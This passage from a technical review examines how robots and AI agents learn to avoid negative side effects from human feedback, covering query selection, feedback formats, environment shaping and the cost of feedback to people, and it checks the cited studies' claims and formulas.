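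Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one of the agent's states covers several real situations that differ in severity. In this example, the expected penalty is 2, which is the right number for deciding whether the robot should push boxes at all but doesn't help it choose a route.

A car that can't detect puddles is slightly better off, because it can slow down everywhere if it has enough slack. But suppose its route has ten moves and three puddles, and it has only enough slack to slow down for three moves. It has learned that driving fast sometimes does harm, but not where. If it picks the three moves at random, it will prevent an average of 0.9 of the three splashes.

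The 2022 study tested the effect of this kind of missing information in both simulations. In box pushing, the researchers removed the surface type from the forest's inputs, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. In driving, they removed puddles and pedestrians, leaving only the car's speed. The agents became worse at reducing side effects, whether they learned from people or by exploring.

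The robot could instead memorize harmful squares by their coordinates, which it needs for its task anyway. But it would have to learn about each square separately, which could take up to 900 answers about pushing in one room (four moves for each of 225 squares). These answers would become useless if somebody moved the rug.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in their taxonomy that when a person provides the feedback, it may be enough for the agent to observe the conditions that trigger the harm. The box robot therefore needs to tell rug from floor, but it doesn't have to detect whether the rug is dirty.

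### Noticing that a feature is missing

Contradictory answers are a clue that the robot's features leave out something that matters. If the features were complete and the owner was consistent, the forest's error would fall towards zero with more answers. Without the surface type, the mean squared error stays at 0.2 × 8² + 0.8 × 2² = 16, however many questions the owner answers.

An owner who wrongly objects to a fifth of harmless pushes produces the same error. The robot could tell the two cases apart by asking about the same square again, because someone who objects to the rug will probably repeat their answer, while someone who answered carelessly may change it. The random queries in the 2022 study never repeat a question, so they don't allow this check.

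*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent must recognize when its representation can't express what a person is trying to teach, and still lists this among the field's challenges. As a possible approach, it cites 2020 work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues on robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections.

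Methods of this kind check how well the robot's possible explanations fit what the person does. A common model gives the probability of a demonstrated route ζ as

P(ζ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(ζ)),

where φ(ζ) contains the totals of each feature along the route, θ contains the weights the person gives those features, and β measures how consistently the person chooses good routes. Suppose the robot's only features are travel time and the number of pushes. An owner who takes 14 moves when 10 would do then looks inefficient whatever weights the robot tries. (A weight that rewarded long trips would favour even longer ones.) The best fit is a low β, which means that the owner seems to choose almost at random. If the owner takes the same detour every time, the robot has good reason to suspect that a feature is missing.

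*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations are a poor guide to how much it matters. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about its distance from a laptop. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour that either pursues or ignores the feature. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may have been busy with the cup. The robot reports that it is uncertain about the distance and asks for new demonstrations.

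In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these requests improved the learned reward by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of true rewards in the test set. New demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018, or by 0.016 when people first saw the robot's current behaviour. The improvement is small. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study shows that people can use a correct diagnosis, but not how often a robot would make one.

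A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with questions about which of two movements the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and relearns the others from scratch. In simulations, this did 13% better than the standard method after five questions. But when the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a badly taught one, it discards useful information and performs worse until the person's answers replace that information.

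Both methods start from a given list of possible features. A robot without "rug" on its list would never calculate how much rug its owner's routes cross, so it could not ask about rugs. Merker and colleagues note that a language model can propose features from a description of the task. It might well suggest the surface under the box, but the robot would still need a sensor to detect that surface. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to remove features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then asks fewer questions, but one of the removed features could matter a great deal to a particular owner.

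### When every plan does harm

Even a robot that knows every penalty may have no less harmful route to take. If the same rug covers the whole floor, every push does equal harm, so the route with the fewest pushes does the least harm. The robot was already taking that route before it received feedback.

If some parts of the rug are more sensitive than others, learning can help up to a point. Suppose the direct route takes 10 pushes over the most sensitive part, with a total penalty of 100, and the only other route takes 14 pushes over a part where each push has a penalty of 5. Taking the second route reduces the total penalty to 70, but more feedback can't reduce it further.

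A designer may be able to make the harm avoidable by adding an action, such as wrapping the box, but feedback about the existing actions can't do that.

According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, users may also accept a system as it is once they learn that it has a side effect it cannot avoid. An agent that can report that no harmless plan exists is therefore useful even if it can't offer an improvement. But a robot that can't tell rug from floor would report the same thing even when a harmless route exists.

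### When harm comes from a sequence of actions

The feedback methods so far assign a penalty to each action and add up the penalties along the route. But people don't always judge harm this way. Someone may tolerate an occasional splash from a passing car but not frequent ones.

Suppose a rug covers 20 squares. Its owner considers one to five dirty squares mild harm, with a penalty of 5 for the whole trip, and six or more severe harm, with a penalty of 10. No fixed penalty per square can reproduce this. If the robot uses 2 per square, it predicts a penalty of 2 for one dirty square, 10 for five and 12 for six. It would take a longer route to dirty one square instead of five, although the owner considers both equally harmful. But it would do little to avoid a sixth square, which doubles the owner's penalty.

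One solution is to record the number of dirty squares in the robot's state. But a full record of everything that might matter can make the state so large that planning becomes impractical. In 2023, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, proposed a more compact memory. A finite state controller is a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them. It works as follows:

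1. After each action, a labelling function reduces what happened to a few yes-or-no facts. For the car, these include whether it was driving fast and whether it went through a puddle with pedestrians nearby.
2. The controller moves to another node with a probability that depends on these facts and on its current node. The node thus summarizes the trip so far.
3. At the end of the trip, the controller predicts no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

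Each training example is a complete trip with one label for its overall harm. The labels don't show which nodes the controller should have passed through, so the training algorithm, expectation–maximization, alternates between estimating the likely nodes and adjusting the controller's probabilities to fit the labels better.

The robot then plans with pairs of a controller node u and an ordinary state s. If σ stands for the facts about a step, the probability of reaching the next pair is

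P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) · δ(u′ | u, σ),

where δ is the probability that the controller moves from u to u′. Each pair carries enough history to predict the harm, so the robot can use ordinary planning methods again. The cost is a larger problem, since eight nodes produce eight times as many states. The planner seeks the highest task reward while limiting both the expected frequency of each kind of harm and the total loss in task performance.

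Srivastava and colleagues trained their controllers on 75 trips in a box-pushing world and 300 in a driving world. With four nodes, the controllers predicted the harm of new trips correctly only 67% of the time in both worlds. With eight, they reached 91% in box pushing and 93% in driving. Adding a ninth node did not improve accuracy further.

The researchers then compared the resulting plans with those from the earlier method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated runs that caused any harm. Both methods had a slack of 20%, and the controllers had to keep the frequency of harm at zero.

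| Agent | Box pushing, immediate harm | Box pushing, harm from sequences | Driving, immediate harm | Driving, harm from sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier method, with perfect knowledge of harm | 97% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Learned controller | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

These results don't show that memory made the difference, because the earlier method failed just as badly on immediate harm, where it needs no memory. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's per-state limit on slack, which was too tight for the robot to wrap the box. In the box world, any dirt on the rug counted as at least mild harm, so a robot that had to avoid all harm could simply have learned never to dirty the rug. The prediction results are better evidence for the controllers, because distinguishing mild from severe harm requires some memory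 of the trip.

Srivastava and colleagues supply the labelling function in advance, so the controllers can't make up for missing features. If a car can't detect puddles, for example, its controller can't count them. The controllers also start afresh on every trip, so they will miss damage that builds up across trips, such as a rug that frays after twenty crossings over several months.

### Changing the surroundings instead

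The owner could also leave the robot alone and put a protective sheet over the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. Companies already adapt buildings to suit their robots. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare. In environment shaping, the purpose is to prevent side effects, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The robot plans the best way to do its task and shows the person a few runs.
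2. The person works out the robot's policy from these runs and estimates the harm. If it is tolerable, the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the most worthwhile change from a list, on the assumption that the robot will keep behaving the same way. If no change is worth its cost, the procedure ends.
4. The robot plans again with this change to the original room. If it can no longer complete the task within the slack, the person rejects the change.
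5. The person estimates the harm again and tries other changes if necessary, keeping the version of the room with the least harm.

The value of a change ω to a room E, given the robot's policy π, is

U(ω) = R_N(π, E) − R_N(π, E_ω) − C(E, ω),

where E_ω is the room after the change, R_N is the total penalty for side effects and C is the cost of the change. In the box-pushing test for this method, each push over the rug had a penalty of 5. Removing the rug cost 0.4 per square and covering it 0.2. Suppose the rug has nine squares and the robot crosses three of them, for a penalty of 15. Removing the rug is then worth 15 − 3.6 = 11.4 and covering it 15 − 1.8 = 13.2, so the person should cover it.

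What the robot's model leaves out is an advantage here, because covering a rug can't affect the robot's plan if the model has no term for rugs. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such changes policy-preserving, and they prove that any change qualifies if it alters only features that don't affect the robot's policy. The robot needs no new sensor, penalty function or extra time for its task. Covering the rug with a sheet also works if the rug runs from wall to wall, or if the harm depends on how many squares the box crosses.

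In the simulated box problem, the list contained 24 possible changes, and it took at most five observed runs to find one that prevented the harm. Considering only three varied options from the list worked about as well as considering all of them, and halved the number of changes the robot had to plan for.

The experiment also tested a robot that learned from up to 500 approvals and rejections, and it failed to reduce the harm. But this comparison strongly favoured shaping. The robot had zero slack, so it had to ignore the feedback if avoiding the rug took any longer. Its state description also lacked any information about rugs or vases, whereas the simulated person who changed the room could calculate the harm for each change. The results show that shaping can work in conditions where feedback is unlikely to, but they don't show that shaping is better under fair conditions.

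The driving test was somewhat fairer because it allowed 25% slack. Driving fast over potholes gave passengers a bumpy ride or damaged the car, and the possible changes included filling potholes and lowering speed limits. Ten observed runs were enough to prevent all harm when the simulated person could try every change. When the person could try only four changes, the harm fell but did not disappear. Feedback failed again, and the researchers attribute this to the state recording only the car's location.

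The method guarantees that the harm will not increase, but not that the result will be tolerable. The list may not contain a good enough change, or the change may cost more than it is worth. The person must also be able to control the surroundings, and a car's owner can rarely do anything about potholes on public roads.

Saisubramanian and colleagues considered a single robot that repeats the same task, and they warn that permanent changes to a room could interfere with other tasks or robots, or cause new side effects. For example, a sheet that protects the rug from the box might get caught in the vacuum cleaner's wheels.

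## Choosing which questions to ask

A robot that asks about random moves wastes most of its questions on harmless moves. It can do much better by choosing its questions, but how it should choose depends on what it already knows. If it has a list of the things its plans might change, it only needs to ask for permission to change them. Without a list, it has to find out which situations cause harm.

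### Asking for permission

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that has such a list. The robot has to turn off a switch in an office as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead go through the open door 1, move box 1 or box 2 out of the way, and open door 2. The slowest option is to walk around all the boxes and then open door 2. Some boxes may hold fragile things, and only the owner knows which.

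The robot's model covers everything in the office, so the only thing it doesn't know is what it is allowed to change. It sorts the features of the office into those it may change (such as its own position), those it must not change, and those whose status it doesn't know. It treats this last group as forbidden until the owner says otherwise.

To plan under this rule, the robot solves a linear programme. The variables x(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, and it maximizes

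Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

Another constraint makes the numbers consistent with how the robot can move. If the programme has a solution that completes the task, the robot can carry it out without asking anybody. The reason to ask anyway is that the owner may find the result needlessly slow.

Many questions aren't worth asking, whatever the answer. The robot finds these by planning repeatedly with different features forbidden. With nothing forbidden, it crosses the carpet. With the carpet forbidden, it moves box 1 and opens door 2. With box 1 forbidden as well, it moves box 2, and with both boxes forbidden, it walks around them. No plan uses box 3 or door 3, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. The remaining four features have 16 subsets, but the robot has to plan for only five because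 it can infer the results for the others.

### Choosing by regret

Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the owner once, with a question about at most k features. The robot chooses the question by minimax regret. Regret here is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question. If Q is the set of features it asks about and C is the set the owner would actually allow it to change, the value of asking is

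u(Q, C) = the value of the best plan that changes no unknown feature outside Q ∩ C.

The maximum regret of a question is

MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)], over every other question Q′ of the same size and every possible C.

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

In the office example, suppose the owner has already said that the robot may open door 2, so the walk around the boxes is permitted. That walk takes 22 moves, while the route over the carpet takes 10, the route past box 1 takes 14 and the route past box 2 takes 16. The robot can ask about one more feature.

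| Question | Worst case | Moves after this question | Moves after the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only box 1 may move | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Box 1 | Only the carpet may get dirty | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Box 2 | Only the carpet may get dirty | 22 | 10 | 12 |

The robot therefore asks about the carpet. If it could ask about two features, it would choose the carpet and box 1. Its maximum regret would then be 6 moves, which occurs when only box 2 may be moved.

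Minimizing maximum regret doesn't require the robot to estimate how the owner will answer. This is convenient in a new building but wasteful when the robot can already predict the answer well. If there is a 5% chance that the owner allows a dirty carpet and a 90% chance that they allow box 1 to move, asking about the carpet saves an average of 0.6 moves and asking about the box saves 7.2. A robot using this criterion would still ask about the carpet.

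Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. The robot usually preferred to walk on carpet, but a carpet-free route along the edge always led to the switch. The method matched an exhaustive search in every case and, as k increased, needed much less computing time than the search did.

They also compared it with a greedy method, which starts from the route with the most to gain and asks about every carpet on it. This method can choose poorly. For example, say the best route takes 10 moves and crosses carpets 1 and 2, a route over only carpet 1 takes 11, a route over only carpet 3 takes 12, and a route that avoids all carpets takes 20. The greedy method asks about carpets 1 and 2, so if only carpet 3 is allowed, the robot takes 20 moves instead of 12, a regret of eight moves. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 reduces the maximum regret to one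 move.

In the tests, the greedy method often did as well as minimax regret for small questions but fell behind as k grew. The advantage of minimax regret was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which gives it 210 possible questions. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, even random questions did well. These comparisons measured maximum regret, which the minimax method minimizes by design, so no other method could have done better. A separate test of average regret, with the same chance of permission for every carpet, is more informative. The minimax method also beat the greedy one on that test, except when permission was very likely or very unlikely.

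Planning time grows exponentially with the number of relevant features, so larger buildings require approximations. These can make the robot's questions worse, but they don't make its behaviour less safe, because it still carries out only plans that the owner's answers permit. This is a stronger guarantee than a learned penalty gives, since a forest can predict a penalty of 0 for a harmful action. But the guarantee covers only the features in the model, so a robot whose model doesn't include carpets will cross them without asking.

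### Finding a permitted route, or proving there is none

If every route to the switch changes something the owner hasn't approved, the robot has no safe plan to improve on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a permitted route or establishes that none exists. If none exists, it reports that it can't do the task safely. The method aims to ask the fewest questions on average, given an estimated probability that the owner will allow each change.

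In a simple version of the problem, two routes go through the same door, and each then crosses a different carpet. The probability that the owner will let the robot open the door is 0.5, and the probability that the owner will let it dirty a given carpet is 0.6. If the robot asks about the door first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the owner refuses, which rules out both routes, and the robot can stop after one question. A more obvious strategy is to pick the route most likely to be permitted and ask first about the feature on it that the owner is most likely to allow. That means starting with a carpet, and it takes 2.24 questions on average.

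The door is a good question because either answer settles a lot. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues use two lists. One contains the features that each route changes, here {door, carpet 1} and {door, carpet 2}. If the owner has forbidden something on every route, no safe plan exists. The other contains the smallest groups of features that would block every route if the owner forbade the whole group, here {door} and {carpet 1, carpet 2}. Once the owner has permitted something in every blocking group, a safe plan exists. The score for asking about a feature that the owner permits with probability p is

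p × (share of the blocking groups that contain it) + (1 − p) × (share of the routes that contain it).

The door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each carpet scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door first.

This score can make the robot ask more questions than necessary when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door has a 90% chance of permission and each carpet only 10%, the robot will probably have to prove that no safe route exists. The door still has the higher score, so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average, compared with 2.09 if it started with the carpets. A second scoring method estimates how many questions would remain after each outcome and weights each estimate by that outcome's probability. It starts with a carpet in this example, but needs more computing time.

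The paper's formula for listing the blocking groups can leave some out, because it keeps only groups that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have an entrance and an exit, with a middle door between the rooms. The formula finds only two groups, the two entrances and the two exits. If the owner permits the left entrance and the right exit, both groups contain a permitted door, so the robot concludes that it has a safe route. But that route also goes through the middle door, which the robot hasn't asked about. The robot wouldn't break any rules, because it would find no permitted plan, but it would have stopped asking too early. It can avoid this by planning again after every answer, as the researchers did in their larger tests.

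In a 6-by-6 grid with walls and up to 14 carpets, both scoring methods needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. They were also much faster than computing that strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. They beat the simpler heuristics when the probabilities of permission varied widely. Looking only at the blocking groups was enough when permission was generally likely, and looking only at the routes was enough when it was generally unlikely. In a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the second scoring method came closest to the ideal, a questioner that already knew all the answers.

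Both methods assume that the robot learns nothing about other features from one answer. But in a real office, an owner who forbids the robot to move one box of glassware will probably forbid it to move the next one. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that if all boxes are known to have the same status, the robot should ask about only one of them.

### What makes a question informative

Without a list of candidates, the robot could ask about whatever it is least sure of. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, object that this ignores how easily a person can answer. Their method weighs the robot's uncertainty about the answer against the person's. In standard notation, the information gain from a question is

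H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where H measures uncertainty in bits and w stands for what the person wants. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the robot knew what the person wanted.

Suppose the robot asks which of two moves on bare floor is better. It can't predict the answer, so its uncertainty is one bit. But the owner has no preference and picks at random, so the second term is also one bit and the robot learns nothing. If it asks instead whether to cross the rug or take four extra moves, it may be just as unsure of the answer. But if the owner has a firm opinion, the second term is zero and the robot gains one bit. A robot that chose its ranking questions by expected gain would avoid many of the comparisons between equally harmless actions that produce false labels.

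Some evidence from real people supports choosing questions by information gain. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the learned reward became accurate faster with these questions than with random ones.

Information is useful only if it might change what the robot does. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) therefore use the expected value of information to choose both what to ask and when. They report getting better results than other techniques while asking fewer questions, in simulations, user studies and tests on real robots. The office robot follows the same principle when it doesn't ask about box 3, because it would learn something about the box but nothing that would change what it does.

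### Sampling where the model was wrong

Anand and Saisubramanian study an agent that starts with no knowledge of its side effects and assumes that all its actions are harmless. Their method, adaptive feedback selection, chooses both the states to ask about and the format of the answer. It works in rounds:

1. The agent groups states with similar features into clusters. It does this with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
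2. It selects a batch of states, taking more from clusters where its predictions were wrong in the last round.
3. It chooses one feedback format and asks about every state in the batch.
4. It retrains its forest on all the answers so far and starts again, until it has used up its budget.

Each round includes at least one state from every cluster. More states come from clusters with a larger average gap between the person's answers and what the agent had predicted. For example, if the average gaps in three clusters are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a batch of 20 states contains 12, 6 and 2 states from those clusters, respectively.

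The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) log(p(l)/q(l)),

where p comes from the answers, q from the predictions, and l runs over the three labels (no side effect, mild or severe). In the 2026 version of the paper, Anand and Saisubramanian calculate p and q as the share of a state's actions with each label. In their example, the agent predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless and a person then called one of them severe. So p is (0.75, 0, 0.25) and q is (1, 0, 0).

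This gap is infinite as defined, because the agent gave zero probability to a label that the person used. A programmer would have to replace the zeros with a small number, and the size of the gap depends on that number. It is about 0.60 with 0.01 and about 1.17 with 0.001.

Counting labels also hides some mistakes. At the edge of the rug, only "right" is harmful. If the agent wrongly predicts that only "up" is harmful, it and the owner each label one action out of four as harmful, so the gap is zero. The agent would then have no reason to ask more questions about similar states, although it is about to push the box onto the rug.

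The method clearly improves on random questions when harm is rare. If each cluster contains one kind of situation, every round includes the rare kind, so the agent doesn't have to find it by chance. The experiments were close to this ideal. The agent used three clusters in each of the first three worlds, and two of those worlds had exactly three combinations of relevant features. In a house with a thousand combinations, three clusters would mix harmful and harmless situations, and some kinds of harm might not turn up for a long time.

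### The formula for choosing a format

In each round, the agent chooses the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the cost to the person of answering in that format, t is the number of the current round and n_f is the number of times the agent has received that format. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The square root is a bonus for formats that the agent has rarely used.

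Both the 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper call V_f the information gain of a format, but put it in the denominator. If V_f measured how much the agent learns, the formula would favour the least informative format. Suppose two formats have the same cost and the same chance of an answer, but V_f is 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other. Without the bonus, the agent would choose the one with 0.2.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) explain V_f better in a workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They call it "information divergence" and say that lower values are better. It is the gap between the answers and the agent's predictions after the agent has learned from those answers, so under this definition it measures the remaining error and belongs in the denominator.

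V_f is still a doubtful measure of how useful a format is. If the agent asks for approval of several moves on bare floor, its predictions will match the answers perfectly, so V_f will be zero and the format's score infinite, although the agent has learned nothing new. The algorithm also sets V_f to zero for every format at the start, so a programmer has to add a minimum value to avoid dividing by zero. A more natural measure of what the agent learned would be the gap between predictions and answers before retraining, which the agent already uses to choose its states. That gap would go in the numerator.

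The results also depend on the costs and probabilities, which the agent receives in advance. The workshop paper uses the values below for the vase and box-pushing worlds. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Format | Probability of an answer | Cost | Probability divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.60 | 5 | 0.120 |
| Annotated corrections | 0.65 | 6 | 0.108 |
| Corrections | 0.70 | 8 | 0.088 |
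| Annotated approval | 0.60 | 7 | 0.086 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.056 |

Some of these values are hard to believe. Approval has the highest cost, though a person only has to say yes or no. Both annotated formats have lower costs than the plain ones, though they require the same answer plus a severity rating. With these values, the agent mostly chose approval and the two annotated formats. When every format had the same cost and probability, it explored at first, then settled on approval or annotated approval. Anand and Saisubramanian explain that these two can provide a label for any action in any state, while corrections are limited to what the agent's current policy does.

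As published, the algorithm subtracts the cost of a feedback format from the budget once per round, however many states the agent asks about, so the budget isn't a count of answers. At a cost of 7, a budget of 400 allows 57 rounds, which at 20 states per round would be more than 1,000 states.

### Tests in four simulated worlds

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in the city, vase and box-pushing worlds they used to compare single formats. They also tested it in the Atari game Freeway, where being hit by a car counts as a severe side effect.

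The experiments compared the agent with one that never asks and one that knows all the penalties. Four other agents also learned from feedback. One always chose the format that took the person the least effort, and another chose the format it was most likely to receive. A third chose formats according to how reliably the person seemed to answer in each, a method called reward inference. The last used adaptive feedback selection but chose at random which states to ask about.

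The full method caused about as little harm as the best of these alternatives, or less, in all four worlds. With the values in the table, demonstrations always have the lowest cost and corrections are always the most likely format, so the comparison includes an agent that relies on corrections alone. It doesn't include one that always asks for annotated corrections.

That omission matters because annotated corrections did best in the workshop paper's test of how well agents could predict side effects. The next table shows results from a vase world in which the agent could avoid all harm. A perfect F1-score is 1.

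| Source of labels | F1-score, mild harm | F1-score, severe harm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 0.85 | 0.82 | 95.7% |
| Corrections | 0.00 | 0.60 | 83.0% |
| Approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 73.9% |
| Annotated approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 73.9% |
| Demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70.8% |

The adaptive agent did much better than most of the single formats. Someone who already knew that annotated corrections worked well in this world would have had no reason to use it, but it is useful when nobody knows beforehand which format works well. In box pushing, the adaptive agent and annotated corrections did about equally well.

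Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare, as it is in Freeway. About 300,000 states in the data had no side effect and about 4,000 had a severe one, so an agent that always predicts no harm is right nearly 99% of the time. The agent that learned from gaze had high accuracy but an F1-score of zero for severe harm.

The 2026 version leaves out Freeway and adds a second stopping rule, under which the agent stops asking when the gap between the answers and its retrained predictions falls below a threshold. In the three remaining worlds, agents using this rule used less of the budget and caused about as much harm as agents using all 400 units. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because an agent that can reproduce the answers it has may still be wrong about situations that nobody has judged.

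Anand and Saisubramanian also tested the method with 30 people and a real robot arm, which had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting objects on a table. Hitting a glass vase with the toy counted as mild harm, and hitting it with the box counted as severe harm. Each participant used four versions of the robot: the full method, the method with random states, the method with demonstrations only, and reward inference. They conclude that adaptive selection is practical and speeds up learning. This study is better evidence than the simulations, but none of the four versions used corrections alone, the format that had reduced harm with the least feedback in simulation.

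### How much slower the task becomes

Anand and Saisubramanian say their method reduces side effects "without affecting the task performance substantially", and the claim also appears in the 2026 version. But the costs they reported in 2024 don't support it in every world. The table shows the average cost of completing the task, and the last column compares the adaptive agent with one that never asks.

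| World | Never asks | Knows all the penalties | Adaptive feedback selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 | +36% |
| Vases | 36.0 | 54.5 | 63.0 | +75% |
| Box pushing | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.2 | +16% |
| Freeway | 61,661.0 | 3,759.8 | 1,726.5 | −97% |

Freeway is a special case because a collision pushes the chicken back, so avoiding cars is part of crossing the road quickly. In the vase world, the cost rose by three quarters. Most people would call that substantial if their robot took seven minutes over a four-minute job. The increase in the city is less certain, since the standard error of the adaptive agent's cost is 13.7, slightly more than the increase. In the vase world, the standard error is only 0.7.

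Most of the extra cost comes from avoiding harm rather than from poor questions. Even the agent that knew all the penalties had a cost 42% higher in the city and 51% higher in the vase world than the agent that never asked. With equal weights on moves and penalties, long detours are often worthwhile.

The adaptive agent's cost in the vase world was still 8.5 higher than the informed agent's. The informed agent has the lowest possible total of cost and penalty, so the adaptive agent's extra moves can't have prevented an equal amount of harm. It probably made some of those moves to avoid things that were harmless. In the city, its cost was slightly lower than the informed agent's, which suggests that it did a little more harm.

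The increase also varies between versions of the experiment. In the workshop paper, the adaptive agent's cost in the vase world with unavoidable harm was 46.9, an increase of 30% instead of 75%. When the agent could avoid all harm, the increase was 6%. An owner who wants a firm limit on delay would do better to combine the same questions with a planner with fixed slack.

### Combining formats

Anand and Saisubramanian also tested pairs of formats in a fixed order. Approval and ranking worked considerably better when combined with corrections or annotated corrections than alone. Combining approval with annotated approval helped much less, and the agent still needed many more answers. This makes sense because the agent asks about random actions in both of those formats, while corrections show it what is wrong with its own route.

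The best order for requesting feedback depended on the world. In box pushing with a small budget, demonstrations followed by corrections led to less harm than the reverse order. In the vase world with unavoidable harm, starting with corrections worked better. The workshop paper found that, in box pushing, corrections worked better before approval than after it.

One possible reason the order matters, even though the agent trains on all its answers together, is that a later label replaces an earlier one for the same action. At the edge of the rug, a correction to "up" wrongly marks "down" and "left" as severe. Approving those moves afterwards removes the mistakes, but if the owner approved them first, the correction overwrites two true labels with false ones. This would explain the result for corrections and approval, though the researchers did not test it.

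They conclude that people can rarely work out the best order in advance, so the agent should choose the format as it learns. The results only partly support this, because they show that no single order is best everywhere but don't show that the agent's formula finds the best one.

### The assumption of accurate answers

Adaptive feedback selection uses the probability ψ to account for people who don't answer. But it assumes that any answer is immediate and correct, and the methods of Zhang and colleagues also treat every answer as true. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people made many mistakes when they corrected real policies.

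With adaptive selection, wrong answers could also affect what the agent asks about next. It asks more questions wherever the answers differ from its predictions, and it can't tell whether it was wrong or the person was careless. A person who answers inconsistently about one part of the house will get more questions about that part. The agent also asks more questions when it can't sense the feature that makes an action harmful. For example, a robot that can't tell rug from bare floor may use a large share of its limited questions to ask about pushing boxes.

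A single wrong answer can be more serious for the office robot. If the owner mistakenly says that box 1 may be moved, the robot treats moving it as permitted from then on and never asks again. The robot could ask for confirmation before changing anything fragile or expensive, but this would add an interruption.

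## What feedback demands of the people who give it

The experiments that compare feedback formats mostly count answers, which leaves out most of what feedback demands of people. They spend time giving answers and also watching the robot while nothing goes wrong. Steering a robot arm around a vase takes skill, and comparing two videos that differ in one small detail takes concentration. A person may have to wait for the next question, or may answer too late for the robot to connect the answer with the right move. People also make mistakes, and somebody has to find them or accept what the robot learns from them.

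Saisubramanian and colleagues describe feedback as generally expensive, especially when it requires constant oversight or demands heavy mental effort from the user. Anand and Saisubramanian assign each feedback format a fixed cost, which is a poor fit for corrections, whose cost depends on how long the person has to watch before the robot does something wrong.

### Answers and hours

Suppose, for illustration, that the box robot takes 80 seconds to complete a run and its owner takes 5 seconds to approve or reject a single move. If the owner watches the whole run and makes one correction, that takes 80 seconds, as long as 16 approvals. A study that counts answers would record the correction as one answer and the approvals as 16.

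Corrections also take more time relative to approvals as the robot learns. If the robot needs four corrections in a run, each takes 20 seconds of watching, as long as four approvals. Once it has improved so much that the owner interrupts only every fifth run, each correction takes 400 seconds, as long as 80 approvals.

This undervalues corrections in one respect, because the robot also learns from the moves that the owner lets pass. A watched run therefore provides at least 40 labels at 2 seconds each, which is less time per label than approval takes. Whether this is a good use of the owner's time depends on whether the robot still needs those labels. Watching it cross the same bare floor for the tenth time adds almost nothing, and the labels are less reliable when the owner isn't paying close attention. The owner also has to be present for the whole run, whereas a question about a single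 move can often wait.

Anand and Saisubramanian list the need for constant guidance as a limitation of corrections. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods that learn from human interventions generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out what it should do instead. The paper's system trains a second agent to do all three jobs but keeps human takeover as a safety fallback, so somebody still has to be available.

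### The price of an example of harm

Random questions take a lot of the owner's time when harmful cases are rare. If 1% of the cases a robot might ask about are harmful, 300 random questions yield an average of three harmful examples, with about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of yielding none. Answering all 300 at 5 seconds each takes the owner 25 minutes. If only 0.1% of cases are harmful, getting an average of three examples takes more than four hours.

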